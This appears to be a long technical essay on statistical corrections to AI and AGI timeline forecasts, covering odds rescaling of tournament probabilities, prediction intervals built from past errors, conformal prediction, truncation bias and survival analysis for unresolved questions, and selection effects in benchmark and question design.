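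Working with probabilities seems to have a real advantage. A forecaster with a wide distribution would not be surprised by much earlier dates, so even modest evidence that her forecasts are too late should move her median a long way.

The LEAP experts' 80% probability of AGI before 2100 can also be corrected. Tripling the odds would raise it to 92%. It is unclear whether a correction learned from questions lasting months or a few years should apply to the rest of the century.

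### Correcting a 1% forecast

Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament look like good candidates for correction. Its superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened, and its subject experts gave 24.6%. Participants also estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

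Suppose someone decides that the four results deserved 50%. Raising 9.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 9.3:

$$\frac{0.50/0.50}{0.097/0.903} \approx 9.3$$

Applying the same factor to the Bostrom question turns the superforecasters' 1% into about 9%. For the experts, raising 24.6% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 3.1, which turns their 9% into about 23%.

The 50% figure does not follow from the data. All four events happened, so a regression on those four alone would raise $a$ without limit, because a higher probability always fits them better. Any estimate below 100% depends on how many similar events did not happen.

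Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 40 events, and four happen. Someone who looks only at those four will see that she gave each just 10%, and may raise all her forecasts to 50%. The expected number of events would then be 20 instead of four, and her Brier score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.25.

Choosing 50% for the tournament means assuming that exactly four other AI events, which the forecasters had thought equally likely, did not happen. The table shows the results of other assumptions, using each group's average as its probability for every event.

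| Similar events that did not happen | Share of events that happened | Superforecasters' 1% becomes | Experts' 9% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 27% | 55% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 12 | 25% | 3% | 9% |
| 37 | 10% | 1% | 3% |

The experts need almost no correction if there were 12 such events, but they were expecting too much if there were 37. We can't get the missing number from the tournament's resolved questions about biological or nuclear weapons, because those questions are little help in judging AI forecasts.

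If each benchmark figure is the probability a forecaster gave to a score at least as high as the one AI reached, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many independent questions. That is a better argument for 50% than its neatness. But the four results were not independent. If they amount to a single surprise, a calibrated superforecaster would be this surprised about one time in ten.

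Rounding also matters more for small probabilities. A stated 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and multiplying the odds by 9.3 turns that range into 4% to 12%. Using Prieto's $b$ of 2.1 instead of the factor of 9.3 would lower the superforecasters' 1% to less than one in 10,000.

Even a well-fitted correction might not suit the Bostrom question, which depends on one philosopher's judgement and his willingness to announce it. Forecasters who underestimated scores on mathematics tests have not necessarily underestimated the chance of such an announcement. A correction fitted to all of the tournament's AI questions, including those that resolve "no", would be much better evidence. But the tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the Bostrom question will have resolved by then.

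## Building prediction intervals from past errors

Remapping a forecaster's probabilities requires a record of full distributions, but many forecasters publish only a single date or number. For these forecasters, we can build an empirical prediction interval, which is a range around the published value with a width based on the sizes of past errors. It can also replace a stated range that has proved too narrow.

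### The Williams–Goodman method

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the method in 1971 for statistical models that forecast a series, such as monthly sales. The forecaster fits a model to the early part of the series, forecasts the periods that follow, and records the errors. She then adds one more observation, refits the model and forecasts again, repeating this until the data run out. Gardner (1988) said this was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since 1971. Computers have since made it easy, and *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) mentions later uses for hurricane tracks, commodity prices and inflation.

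With human forecasts there is no model to refit, so the steps are simpler:

1. Collect the errors on past forecasts and group them by horizon (how far ahead each forecast looked).
2. Within each horizon, sort the errors and find their quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. Place those quantiles around the new forecast for the same horizon.

Suppose a forecaster gave nine events a median wait of two years each. All nine have happened, with error ratios of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4. With nine errors, the smallest serves as the 10th percentile and the largest as the 90th. If she now expects another event in two years, her 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.8 years.

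The median of her past ratios is 0.8, so the interval's median is 1.6 years instead of the two she forecast. Keeping the average error (here the median) corrects both her bias and her spread. If she isn't confident the bias will continue, she can centre the errors first by dividing every ratio by 0.8. The median then stays at two years, and the errors only set the interval's width.

The Gaussian version replaces the sorted errors with a normal distribution that has the same standard deviation. The logarithms of her nine ratios have a standard deviation of 0.56, and 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. Her interval therefore runs from two years divided by 2.04 to two years times 2.04.

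| Version | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted errors, average error kept | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Sorted errors, centred | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Gaussian, centred | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |

The upper bounds of the two centred versions differ by almost two years because one late event sets the 90th percentile of the sorted errors. The Gaussian version depends less on any single event, but it will understate the risk of long delays if they are more common than a normal distribution implies.

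None of the three versions uses the forecaster's own view of how uncertain each question is. A pair of two-year forecasts will get intervals of the same width even if she finds one much harder than the other.

### When past errors beat a model's own formula

Forecasting models usually come with a formula for calculating prediction intervals, but the formula assumes that the model is right. A study of 1,001 data series, *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, found that these intervals covered about the right share of the data used to fit the models. When the models forecast new data, far more observations fell outside the intervals than the formulas implied.

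Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, simulated series of 120 observations to find out when intervals built from past errors do better than those built from theoretical formulas. They built 80% intervals both ways and counted how many new values fell inside. The table gives results for the Gaussian version with the average error kept.

| Mistake in the forecasting model | Steps ahead | Theoretical intervals covered | Empirical intervals covered |
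|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 79% | 79% |
| None | 10 | 74% | 74% |
| Forecasts too high by one standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 59% | 79% |
| Expects a series that returns to its average to drift freely | 10 | 92% | 77% |
| Expects a freely drifting series to return to its average | 10 | 67% | 73% |

The empirical intervals performed almost as well as the theoretical ones when the model was right and much better when it was badly wrong. In another test, on the exchange rates of nine currencies against the dollar, the empirical intervals performed similarly with either of two standard forecasting models, while the theoretical intervals depended heavily on the choice of model.

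Lee and Scholtes also proved that empirical intervals reach the right coverage on average as the record grows, even if the forecasting method is poor. The proof assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. They advise having at least 120 observations for forecasts of up to ten steps ahead. AI forecasting records are far shorter. Even the 69 outcomes in Prieto's tournament were spread over many horizons, which leaves few errors at each one.

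### Evidence from energy and economic forecasts

The simulated bias was constant, which made it easy to correct. Kaack and colleagues tested the method on real forecasts, the US Energy Information Administration's yearly projections of 18 quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. They built intervals from the errors of projections up to 2002 and tested them on projections from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009. They compared methods with a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, which rewards intervals that are both narrow and accurate.

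The Gaussian version with a centred error distribution did best for nine of the 18 quantities. Sorted errors did best for four when centred and for two when the average error was kept. For the other three, the quantity's own past variation gave the best width, without using forecast errors.

The agency also published high and low scenarios around its main projection, and Kaack and colleagues found that the Gaussian version beat them for all 18 quantities. On average, only 14% of actual values fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The comparison is partly unfair, because the agency attaches no probability to its scenarios and usually changes one assumption at a time. But when the researchers treated the scenario range as a much wider normal distribution, the best empirical method still did significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption. They assumed in their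 significance tests that the errors were independent, but errors from neighbouring years were often similar, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

Correcting for past bias made the agency's point forecasts worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. This can happen when the errors change direction, as they did for coal prices, which the agency overestimated for many years and then underestimated.

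Agovic (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, found another reversal in the same agency's monthly forecasts. Its year-ahead forecasts of US crude oil production were on average 8.7% too high up to July 2008 and 3.1% too low afterwards. The bias looked small over the whole period because the two errors partly cancelled, much as opposite errors did in Prieto's tournament.

Agovic also found that sorted errors generally beat the Gaussian version, which underestimated the chance of extreme price spikes. Agovic had far more errors to sort, from 245 monthly reports, so the shape of the distribution was easier to estimate. However, the scores seem to cover the same years as the errors used to build the intervals, which would favour a method that copies the exact shape of past errors. For a short AI record, the Gaussian version seems the better choice.

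Since late 2007, the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has similarly published the typical size of past errors alongside its economic forecasts. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. The method uses the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) at each horizon over the previous 20 years. A range of one such error on either side of the forecast covered about 70% of outcomes, close to the 68% expected from a normal distribution. Reifschneider and Tulip warn that their tests probably had little power to detect a problem.

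The committee centres its ranges on its own forecasts, so past errors affect only the width. It uses these errors instead of asking members to state ranges. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that people's stated ranges are regularly too narrow, even when they are experts who have been warned about overconfidence. Members also judge whether uncertainty is higher or lower than usual, which partly makes up for using the same width for every forecast at a given horizon.

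The committee now forecasts up to about four years ahead, but for many years it forecast at most a year and a half ahead, so its own record was too short to estimate the errors of its longer forecasts. It therefore pools its errors with those of five other groups, including its staff and private forecasters. This is reasonable because the groups are about equally accurate. Pooling would also give AI forecasters a longer record, but their errors differ much more, and some predict dates that are too early while others predict dates that are too late.

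### How errors grow with the horizon

No set of scored AI forecasts looks nearly as far ahead as the LEAP experts' 24 years, so the width of any prediction interval at that distance has to come from a rule about how errors grow. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives such a rule for the cost of technologies.

They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average of $\mu$ a year, plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year. A forecaster estimates the trend, $\hat\mu$, from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. Her error is

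$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the shock in each future year. If the shocks are independent, their sum has a variance of $K^2\tau$. The estimated trend has a variance of $K^2/m$, and extending it for $\tau$ years multiplies that by $\tau^2$. Adding the two gives

$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The table gives the square root of the part in brackets, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

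| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 15 yearly changes | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 4.9 |

Uncertainty about the trend and future shocks contribute equal variance when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. For a 24-year forecast from five yearly changes, it contributes nearly five times as much variance as future shocks do. A short record also gives a poor estimate of $K$. This multiplies the expected squared error, when divided by the estimated $K^2$, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five yearly changes ($m = 5$).

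Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. They used six years of cost data at a time to make more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implied. Each shock tended to go in the same direction as the one before, and a version of the formula that allowed for this fitted well. Longer records reduced the errors about as much as expected.

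The test probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The test excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which ones those would be.

For solar panels, they had 33 yearly changes, with prices falling by about 10% a year and $K$ at 0.15. Despite this steady trend, their forecast from 2013 still gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

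The formula describes the error in a cost on a given date, but AGI forecasts are about when something will happen. Dividing the typical error by the yearly rate of progress turns it into an approximate error in time. As a fraction of the wait, this is

$$\frac{K}{|\mu|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With the solar figures, the typical error is about 72% of a five-year wait but only 40% of a 24-year one. Both would be about a third higher if shocks tended to follow each other. Good and bad years partly cancel over a long period, so applying percentage errors from short forecasts to a long one would make its prediction interval too wide. With only five yearly changes to work from, the figures are 95% and 74%, so the difference is much smaller. AI benchmarks have short histories, so it is reasonable to assume that their errors grow roughly in proportion to the wait, as long as the underlying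 trend does not change.

Some AI forecasts predict progress from computing power instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) studied a similar method, which predicts costs from the total amount produced, and calculated its errors as though the forecaster already knew future production. An AI forecaster who calculates errors this way needs to widen the prediction interval to include the uncertainty about how much computing power there will be.

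### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which computer scientists have developed since the late 1990s, also builds intervals from past errors, but it guarantees their coverage even with a small record. The simplest version ignores the direction of each error and sorts the errors by size. For an interval with coverage $1-\alpha$ from $n$ past errors, the forecaster takes the error at position

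$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up to a whole number. She then extends the interval by that amount on both sides of the new forecast.

For the forecaster with nine past events, an 80% interval uses the eighth smallest error. When errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, that error comes from the event that took 2.4 times as long as forecast. Her interval for the new two-year forecast runs from 0.8 years (two divided by 2.4) to 4.8 years (two times 2.4).

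The guarantee assumes only that the new error is equally likely to take any place when all ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The new error then has an eight in ten chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine past errors. The errors need not be normally distributed, and the forecaster need not be accurate, though a poor forecaster gets wider intervals. With only nine past errors, the method gives an infinitely wide 95% interval, because it would need a tenth past error to set the limit. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors.

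The counting argument requires the past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable, and so are some correlated ones. The error on an AGI forecast probably isn't exchangeable with past errors on AI questions, because AGI is a different kind of event, usually at a longer horizon, and nobody drew it at random from a collection of AI questions. Even if it were, the guaranteed 80% coverage would be an average over many sets of errors, and coverage for AGI in particular could differ.

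A forecaster who publishes ranges can use a variant that accounts for how uncertain she was about each question. She divides each past error by the width of the range she gave for that question before sorting, then multiplies the result by the width of her new range, so questions she finds harder get wider intervals. This variant assumes that she can tell which questions are harder, but not that her ranges are wide enough.

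### How narrow AI forecasts have been

By mid-2021, Metaculus had resolved 16 numeric questions relevant to the speed or safety of AI progress. Only two of the answers fell inside the central 50% range that the site gave a quarter of the way through each question's life. A calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, she would get two or fewer in about one of every 480 such sets.

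The errors were evenly split between the two directions, so the problem seems to be spread rather than bias. By contrast, in the 2022 survey of AI researchers that Alexander graded, the forecasts that missed were all too late. Wider intervals could have covered the milestones that arrived early, but moving the forecasts earlier would have fixed the problem with much less loss of precision.

Assuming normal errors centred on the forecast, the Metaculus result implies a widening factor:

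1. The share of outcomes inside the range was 2/16, or 12.5%.
2. In a normal distribution, the central 50% extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle. This is the range as forecast.
3. The central 12.5% extends only 0.157 standard deviations. This is how far the same range reached in the distribution of actual errors.
4. The range is the same in both cases, so $0.674\,\sigma_{\text{forecast}} = 0.157\,\sigma_{\text{actual}}$.

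$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{actual}}}{\sigma_{\text{forecast}}} = \frac{0.674}{0.157} \approx 4.3$$

The forecast spread was therefore about 4.3 times too small, but two hits out of 16 is a very rough measurement. The exact 95% limits on the true share are 1.6% and 38.3%. If the true share were outside those limits, a count as extreme as two would be very unlikely. A share of 38.3% corresponds to 0.50 standard deviations and a spread about 1.35 times too small, while 1.6% corresponds to 0.019 standard deviations and a spread about 35 times too small. The limits would be wider still if the questions were related.

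The assumed shape of the distribution matters much less. The factor is 4.3 with a normal distribution and 5.2 with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails.

Prieto's later tournament offers a rough check. More than half of the shortfalls there landed below the 10th percentile. If errors are normal, the spread was at least 1.9 times too small on that side, although extremising may explain some of the difference. Together, the two results are good evidence that numeric AI forecasts on Metaculus were too narrow, but not that 4.3 is the right correction.

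It is also unclear how much either result has to do with AGI. Both Metaculus outcomes inside the range were counts of research papers, which tend to follow steady trends. Some of the misses had causes unrelated to the pace of AI research, such as cryptocurrency miners driving up the price of graphics chips. Surprises can upset AGI forecasts too, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### What widening does to a deadline

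Widening a forecast around a fixed median pulls the probability of any deadline towards 50%. If the forecast is normal on a logarithmic scale, with median wait $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then widening it by a factor $c$ changes the probability that the event happens by time $t$ to

$$F'(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{c\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing by a larger number moves the value in brackets closer to zero, where the probability is 50%, but never past it. Deadlines before the median become more likely to be met, and deadlines after it become less likely.

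The table applies this to the forecaster whose AGI distribution has a median of ten years and quartiles at five and twenty.

| AGI within | Original forecast | Widened by 1.35 | Widened by 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| 2.5 years | 9% | 16% | 38% |
| 5 years | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| 40 years | 91% | 84% | 62% |

Widening her interval by a factor of 4.3 puts her quartiles at about six months and 197 years. Widening it by a factor of 35 would put the upper quartile hundreds of billions of years away. Part of the problem is that the 4.3 came from questions with their own scales, some of them linear, and here it multiplies the spread of a logarithm. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely within a year also has reasons, such as what current systems still fail at. The misses on 16 unrelated questions are not a good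 enough reason to raise her probability from 1% to 30%.

The pull towards 50% depends on the median staying fixed. If she also keeps the average past error, and this moves her median from ten years to seven, her probability for a deadline of eight years rises from below 50% to above it, however wide the interval is.

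## Allowing for questions that have not resolved yet

Multiplying waits, fitting regressions, remapping probabilities and building intervals all start from forecasts with known outcomes. When the forecast is a date, a known outcome usually means that the event has happened, so early events are overrepresented. If an unbiased forecaster gives many events a median wait of ten years and someone checks after three, every event that has happened will have an error ratio of at most 0.3. The later events that would balance them have not happened yet. This truncation bias makes forecasters seem to expect events too late, and correcting for that apparent error moves AGI forecasts earlier.

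Suppose a forecaster makes 100 of these ten-year forecasts, each with quartiles at five and twenty years. The table shows what a grader would find after three years if the true median wait is what the forecaster expects, half that, or double that.

| True median wait | Events that happen within three years | Geometric mean of their error ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 31 | 0.16 |
| 10 years | 12 | 0.18 |
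| 20 years | 3 | 0.20 |

The true wait quadruples from the top of the table to the bottom, and the number of events that have happened falls by a factor of about ten, but the average error ratio barely changes. A grader who looks only at the finished events ignores the most useful figure, which is how many of the 100 have happened.

Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak. If they estimate the delay from infection to symptoms using only people who already have symptoms, they miss recent infections with long delays. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that this can make the estimated average delay too short. Leaving out cases this way is called truncation. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) distinguishes it from censoring,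 in which a case stays in the data with only part of its outcome known. Unlike epidemiologists, forecast graders can usually look up the missing cases, which are the open questions, and put them back.

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a version of this problem too. The question "Will the Taliban capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026?" could resolve "yes" on any day, but it could not resolve "no" until the deadline. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Her forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed, and then they looked right. Lehmann also examined the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, and they were in the data only because the events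 had already happened. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, compared with the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. (Metaculus adjusts for this in its public track record.)

Lehmann proposes leaving out every question with a deadline in the future, even if it has already resolved. This can delay grading for a long time. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and a grader following this rule could not assess them until 2038. Lehmann prefers forecasts that give a probability for every date, because the grader can then work out how likely each event was to have happened by today. Many AI date forecasts already do this.

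Comparing short waits with long ones can also mislead if the events are grouped by how long they actually took. If a grader puts events that took less than a year in one group and the rest in another, the first group will have too many events that came earlier than forecast, and the second too many that came later. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look miscalibrated in both groups. Grouping the events by their forecast waits avoids this.

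### Metaculus' AI date questions

In mid-2021 Metaculus had 41 questions about when an AI event would happen, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the crowd's median date, and five of those six came before its lower quartile. Judging by the resolved questions alone, the crowd expected AI events to happen much later than they did.

But most of the 41 questions had long horizons, so the few that resolved by 2021 were likely to be those whose events happened early. A fairer test compares the number of events the crowd expected by mid-2021 with the number that happened. The table makes this comparison using the crowd's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

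| Forecast probability of resolving by mid-2021 | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All questions | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The expected total covers a wide range because the data gave only the quartiles of each forecast. For 30 of the questions, the probability was below 25%, which could mean 24% or nearly zero. The other 11 questions are more informative. The crowd expected between 5.75 and 8.5 of them to resolve, and four did.

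The full count therefore slightly suggests that the crowd expected AI events too soon, whereas the seven resolved questions suggest the opposite. But the evidence is weak, and much of it comes from the five questions with a probability of at least 75%, two of which resolved. If these questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see two or fewer resolve at most 10% of the time. According to comments on the site, one of the three that stayed open perhaps should have resolved. Counting it makes three out of five, and a calibrated crowd would see three or fewer resolve up to 37% of the time.

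Some of the other open questions may have had the same problem, since a question can stay open long after its event has happened. The person who wrote many of the site's unresolved AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

### Using open questions in the estimate

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, has a standard way to combine finished and unfinished waits. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes how each case enters the calculation. In forecasting terms, a resolved question contributes the probability density at the date of the event, and an open one contributes the probability of lasting this long:

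$$L = \prod_{\text{resolved}} f(t_i) \times \prod_{\text{open}} \left[1 - F(c_j)\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the wait for an event that has happened, $c_j$ is how long an unresolved question has been open, $F$ is the probability that the event happens by a given time, and $f$ is the corresponding density. The best estimate is the distribution that makes $L$ largest.

Suppose a grader watches ten questions for three years, all with ten-year medians. One event happens after one year, another after two, and the other eight questions stay open. The two resolved questions have error ratios of 0.1 and 0.2, with a geometric mean of 0.14. Multiplying a ten-year AGI median by 0.14 would cut it to 17 months.

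The simplest way to include the other eight is to assume exponential waiting times, which means that an event that has not happened yet is always equally likely to happen in the next month. If the yearly rate is $\lambda$, the density at time $t$ is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ and the probability of lasting until $c$ is $e^{-\lambda c}$, so

$$L = \lambda e^{-\lambda} \times \lambda e^{-2\lambda} \times \left(e^{-3\lambda}\right)^8 = \lambda^2 e^{-27\lambda}$$

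This is largest when $\lambda = 2/27$, or two events in 27 years of watching (one year, plus two, plus eight times three). The median of an exponential distribution is $\ln 2/\lambda$, and dividing it by the forecast median gives

$$k = \frac{27 \times \ln 2}{2 \times 10} \approx 0.94$$

The ten-year AGI median becomes 9.4 years instead of 1.4. If the questions have different forecast medians, the grader can divide the time she watched each question by its median, add up the results, multiply the sum by $\ln 2$ and divide by the number of resolved questions.

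Leaving out the open questions can move the correction in the wrong direction. Suppose a third event happens after two and a half years. This is evidence of faster progress, so the estimate of $k$ from all ten questions falls from 0.94 to 0.61. But the geometric mean for the finished events rises from 0.14 to 0.17, because the third event took longer than the first two.

A grader who had lost the list of open questions could try dividing the density for each finished event by its probability of happening within three years. This would not help much in the original example, because the best-fitting median is infinite. The two waits average 1.5 years, the middle of the three-year window. Very rare events that happened within the window would have the same average, because they would be spread evenly over it.

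Even with all ten questions, two events are too few for a precise estimate, and a rough 95% interval for $k$ runs from 0.26 to 7.7. The estimate also depends on the shape of the forecaster's distributions. With exponential waits, a calibrated forecaster would expect 1.9 of the ten events within three years. If her distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with quartiles at five and twenty years, she would expect 1.2. Two early events are then more surprising, and the estimate of $k$ falls to 0.67.

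### The accelerated failure time model

The exponential calculation is a special case of the accelerated failure time model, which assumes that one factor speeds up or slows down every wait:

$$\ln T_i = \ln m_i + \ln k + s\,\varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the actual wait, $m_i$ is the forecast median and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. If $\varepsilon_i$ follows the forecaster's own distribution around her median, then $k$ and $s$ correct the centre and width of her AGI forecast. The grader finds the values of $k$ and $s$ that maximize $L$, using resolved and open questions together.

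Replacing $\ln m_i$ with $b \ln m_i$ turns the model into a regression of actual waits on forecast waits, without the distortion from leaving out late events. The grader could also let $k$ differ between benchmarks and other kinds of question, though estimating each extra parameter requires more data.

The same method can handle events without an exact date. An event that happened between two checks contributes the probability of its happening between them. With a geometric mean, an event that had already happened when the forecaster answered turns the whole correction into zero. The grader could avoid this by using the same method and counting the event as happening before the first check.

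The model usually assumes that a question is open only because its event has not happened yet, and that being open gives no other clue to the event's date. *Debiased machine learning for counterfactual survival functionals based on left-truncated right-censored data* (2024) notes that most existing methods rely heavily on assumptions of this kind or about the shape of the distribution. If some of the events in Metaculus' overdue questions had already happened, those questions would break the assumption, and treating them as open would make $k$ too high.

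Questions that drop out could bias the estimate in either direction. If AI companies stop reporting a benchmark because their models have nearly solved it, the missing events were about to happen and $k$ comes out too high, but it comes out too low if they stop because nobody is making progress. Clinical trials have a similar problem with patients who drop out. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) suggests treating these patients differently from others whose event was not observed, for example by assigning them some risk of having had the event. A forecast grader could do the same with withdrawn questions and see how much the estimate changes.

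In its usual form, the model also assumes that every event will happen eventually. The LEAP experts gave a 20% probability that AGI would not arrive before 2100, and some of that may reflect the possibility that it never will. Cure models allow for events that never happen, but a few years of data on open questions can't show whether an event will happen much later or never.

Lehmann argues that survival analysis is not a close match for forecasting because it usually studies one population, such as patients or machine parts, while forecasts can concern unrelated events. The accelerated failure time model partly addresses this because each question keeps its own forecast distribution and the questions share only the correction. A shared correction is still a strong assumption for AI, where forecasters have predicted progress that was too slow on some kinds of question and too fast on others.

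### The Mathematical Olympiad result

The Olympiad question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could be scored in 2025 only because AI had won gold. A grader can avoid this selection bias by asking whether AI would win gold by mid-2025 (superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%). This works only if she treats the tournament's other date questions the same way, scoring "no" for each event that had not happened by then.

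One of these questions was when "advanced AI" would arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes this as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the median expert said 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the first 38 resolved questions, it listed this one among those to follow by 2030.

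Both groups gave advanced AI less than a 5% chance of arriving by mid-2025, so the question unsurprisingly stayed open. If advanced AI and the Olympiad result were independent, counting both questions raises the chance of at least one arrival by then to at most 7% for superforecasters and 13% for experts. The lack of advanced AI by mid-2025 is also weak evidence against even a drastic correction. If the superforecasters' predicted waits should have been a tenth as long, their median for advanced AI would have been mid-2026, and the question would still have had about a 70% chance of being open in mid-2025.

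The Olympiad result would be less surprising if the forecasters had also answered other date questions that are still open. If the events in those questions were independent and each as unlikely to arrive early as the Olympiad result, an even chance of at least one early arrival would take about 30 questions at the superforecasters' probability and eight at the experts'. Truncation bias could therefore explain the experts' error more easily than the superforecasters'.

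LEAP's forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, which has an error ratio just under 0.1, needs the same treatment. The survey was only about a year old by October 2026, so any forecast with a 13-year median that had resolved by then would have a ratio below 0.1, whether or not the panel was biased. The median expert's 10% probability of a solution by 2027 measures the error more fairly than the ratio does, but using it to correct an AGI forecast would require the panel's other long-range questions, including those that have not resolved yet.

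## Which AI questions get written and scored

Survival analysis can include open questions in a forecaster's record, but not questions that nobody wrote. A question affects a correction only if someone writes it, forecasters answer it, someone resolves it, and the person making the correction learns the result. Questions drop out at each step, and those that remain can make forecasters seem to expect slower or faster progress than they really do.

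### Writing

A question is much easier to get onto a forecasting site if its answer will be a published number. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for criteria that leave little room for discretion and recommend data that a reliable source publishes regularly. The site rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. Benchmark scores, supercomputer rankings and counts of papers fit these rules well.

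Computing power is also easy to quantify, which may be why it accounted for seven of the 15 predictions in the AI Futures Project's first grading of *AI 2027*. Those seven raised the average pace, which made the rescaled dates earlier. The mean over all 15 was 75% of the forecast pace, so if the seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged 53%.

Question writers also prefer questions whose answers look uncertain. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, mostly about geopolitics. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This choice doesn't obviously bias the evidence in either direction, but it leaves a gap for very likely and very unlikely events. A correction fitted to such questions is little help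 to someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date.

When a forecasting question about a benchmark looks uncertain, current AI usually fails that benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Contributors tried their questions on leading models before submitting them, and the organisers rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and human reviewers chose from these. The best model scored 13.4% at release, and Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start between 0.1% and 10% on any new benchmark.

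This screening can make later progress look faster than it is. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 gives an extreme example in which a developer tests a model on draft questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, so the model starts at 0%. If its mistakes were pure chance, a new model of the same ability would score 70%.

A model's mistakes are partly due to chance, so its score can rise on a second attempt at the questions it missed, even if it hasn't improved. Suppose a model always answers 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, answers another 200 correctly half the time, and never answers the last 200 correctly. On one attempt it misses about 300 questions, and only these are kept for the benchmark. On a second attempt, the same model gets about 50 of them right, so its score rises from 0% to about 17%. If a forecaster judged the pace of AI correctly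 but didn't allow for this effect, her forecast would look too slow, and correcting for that apparent error would move her AGI date too early.

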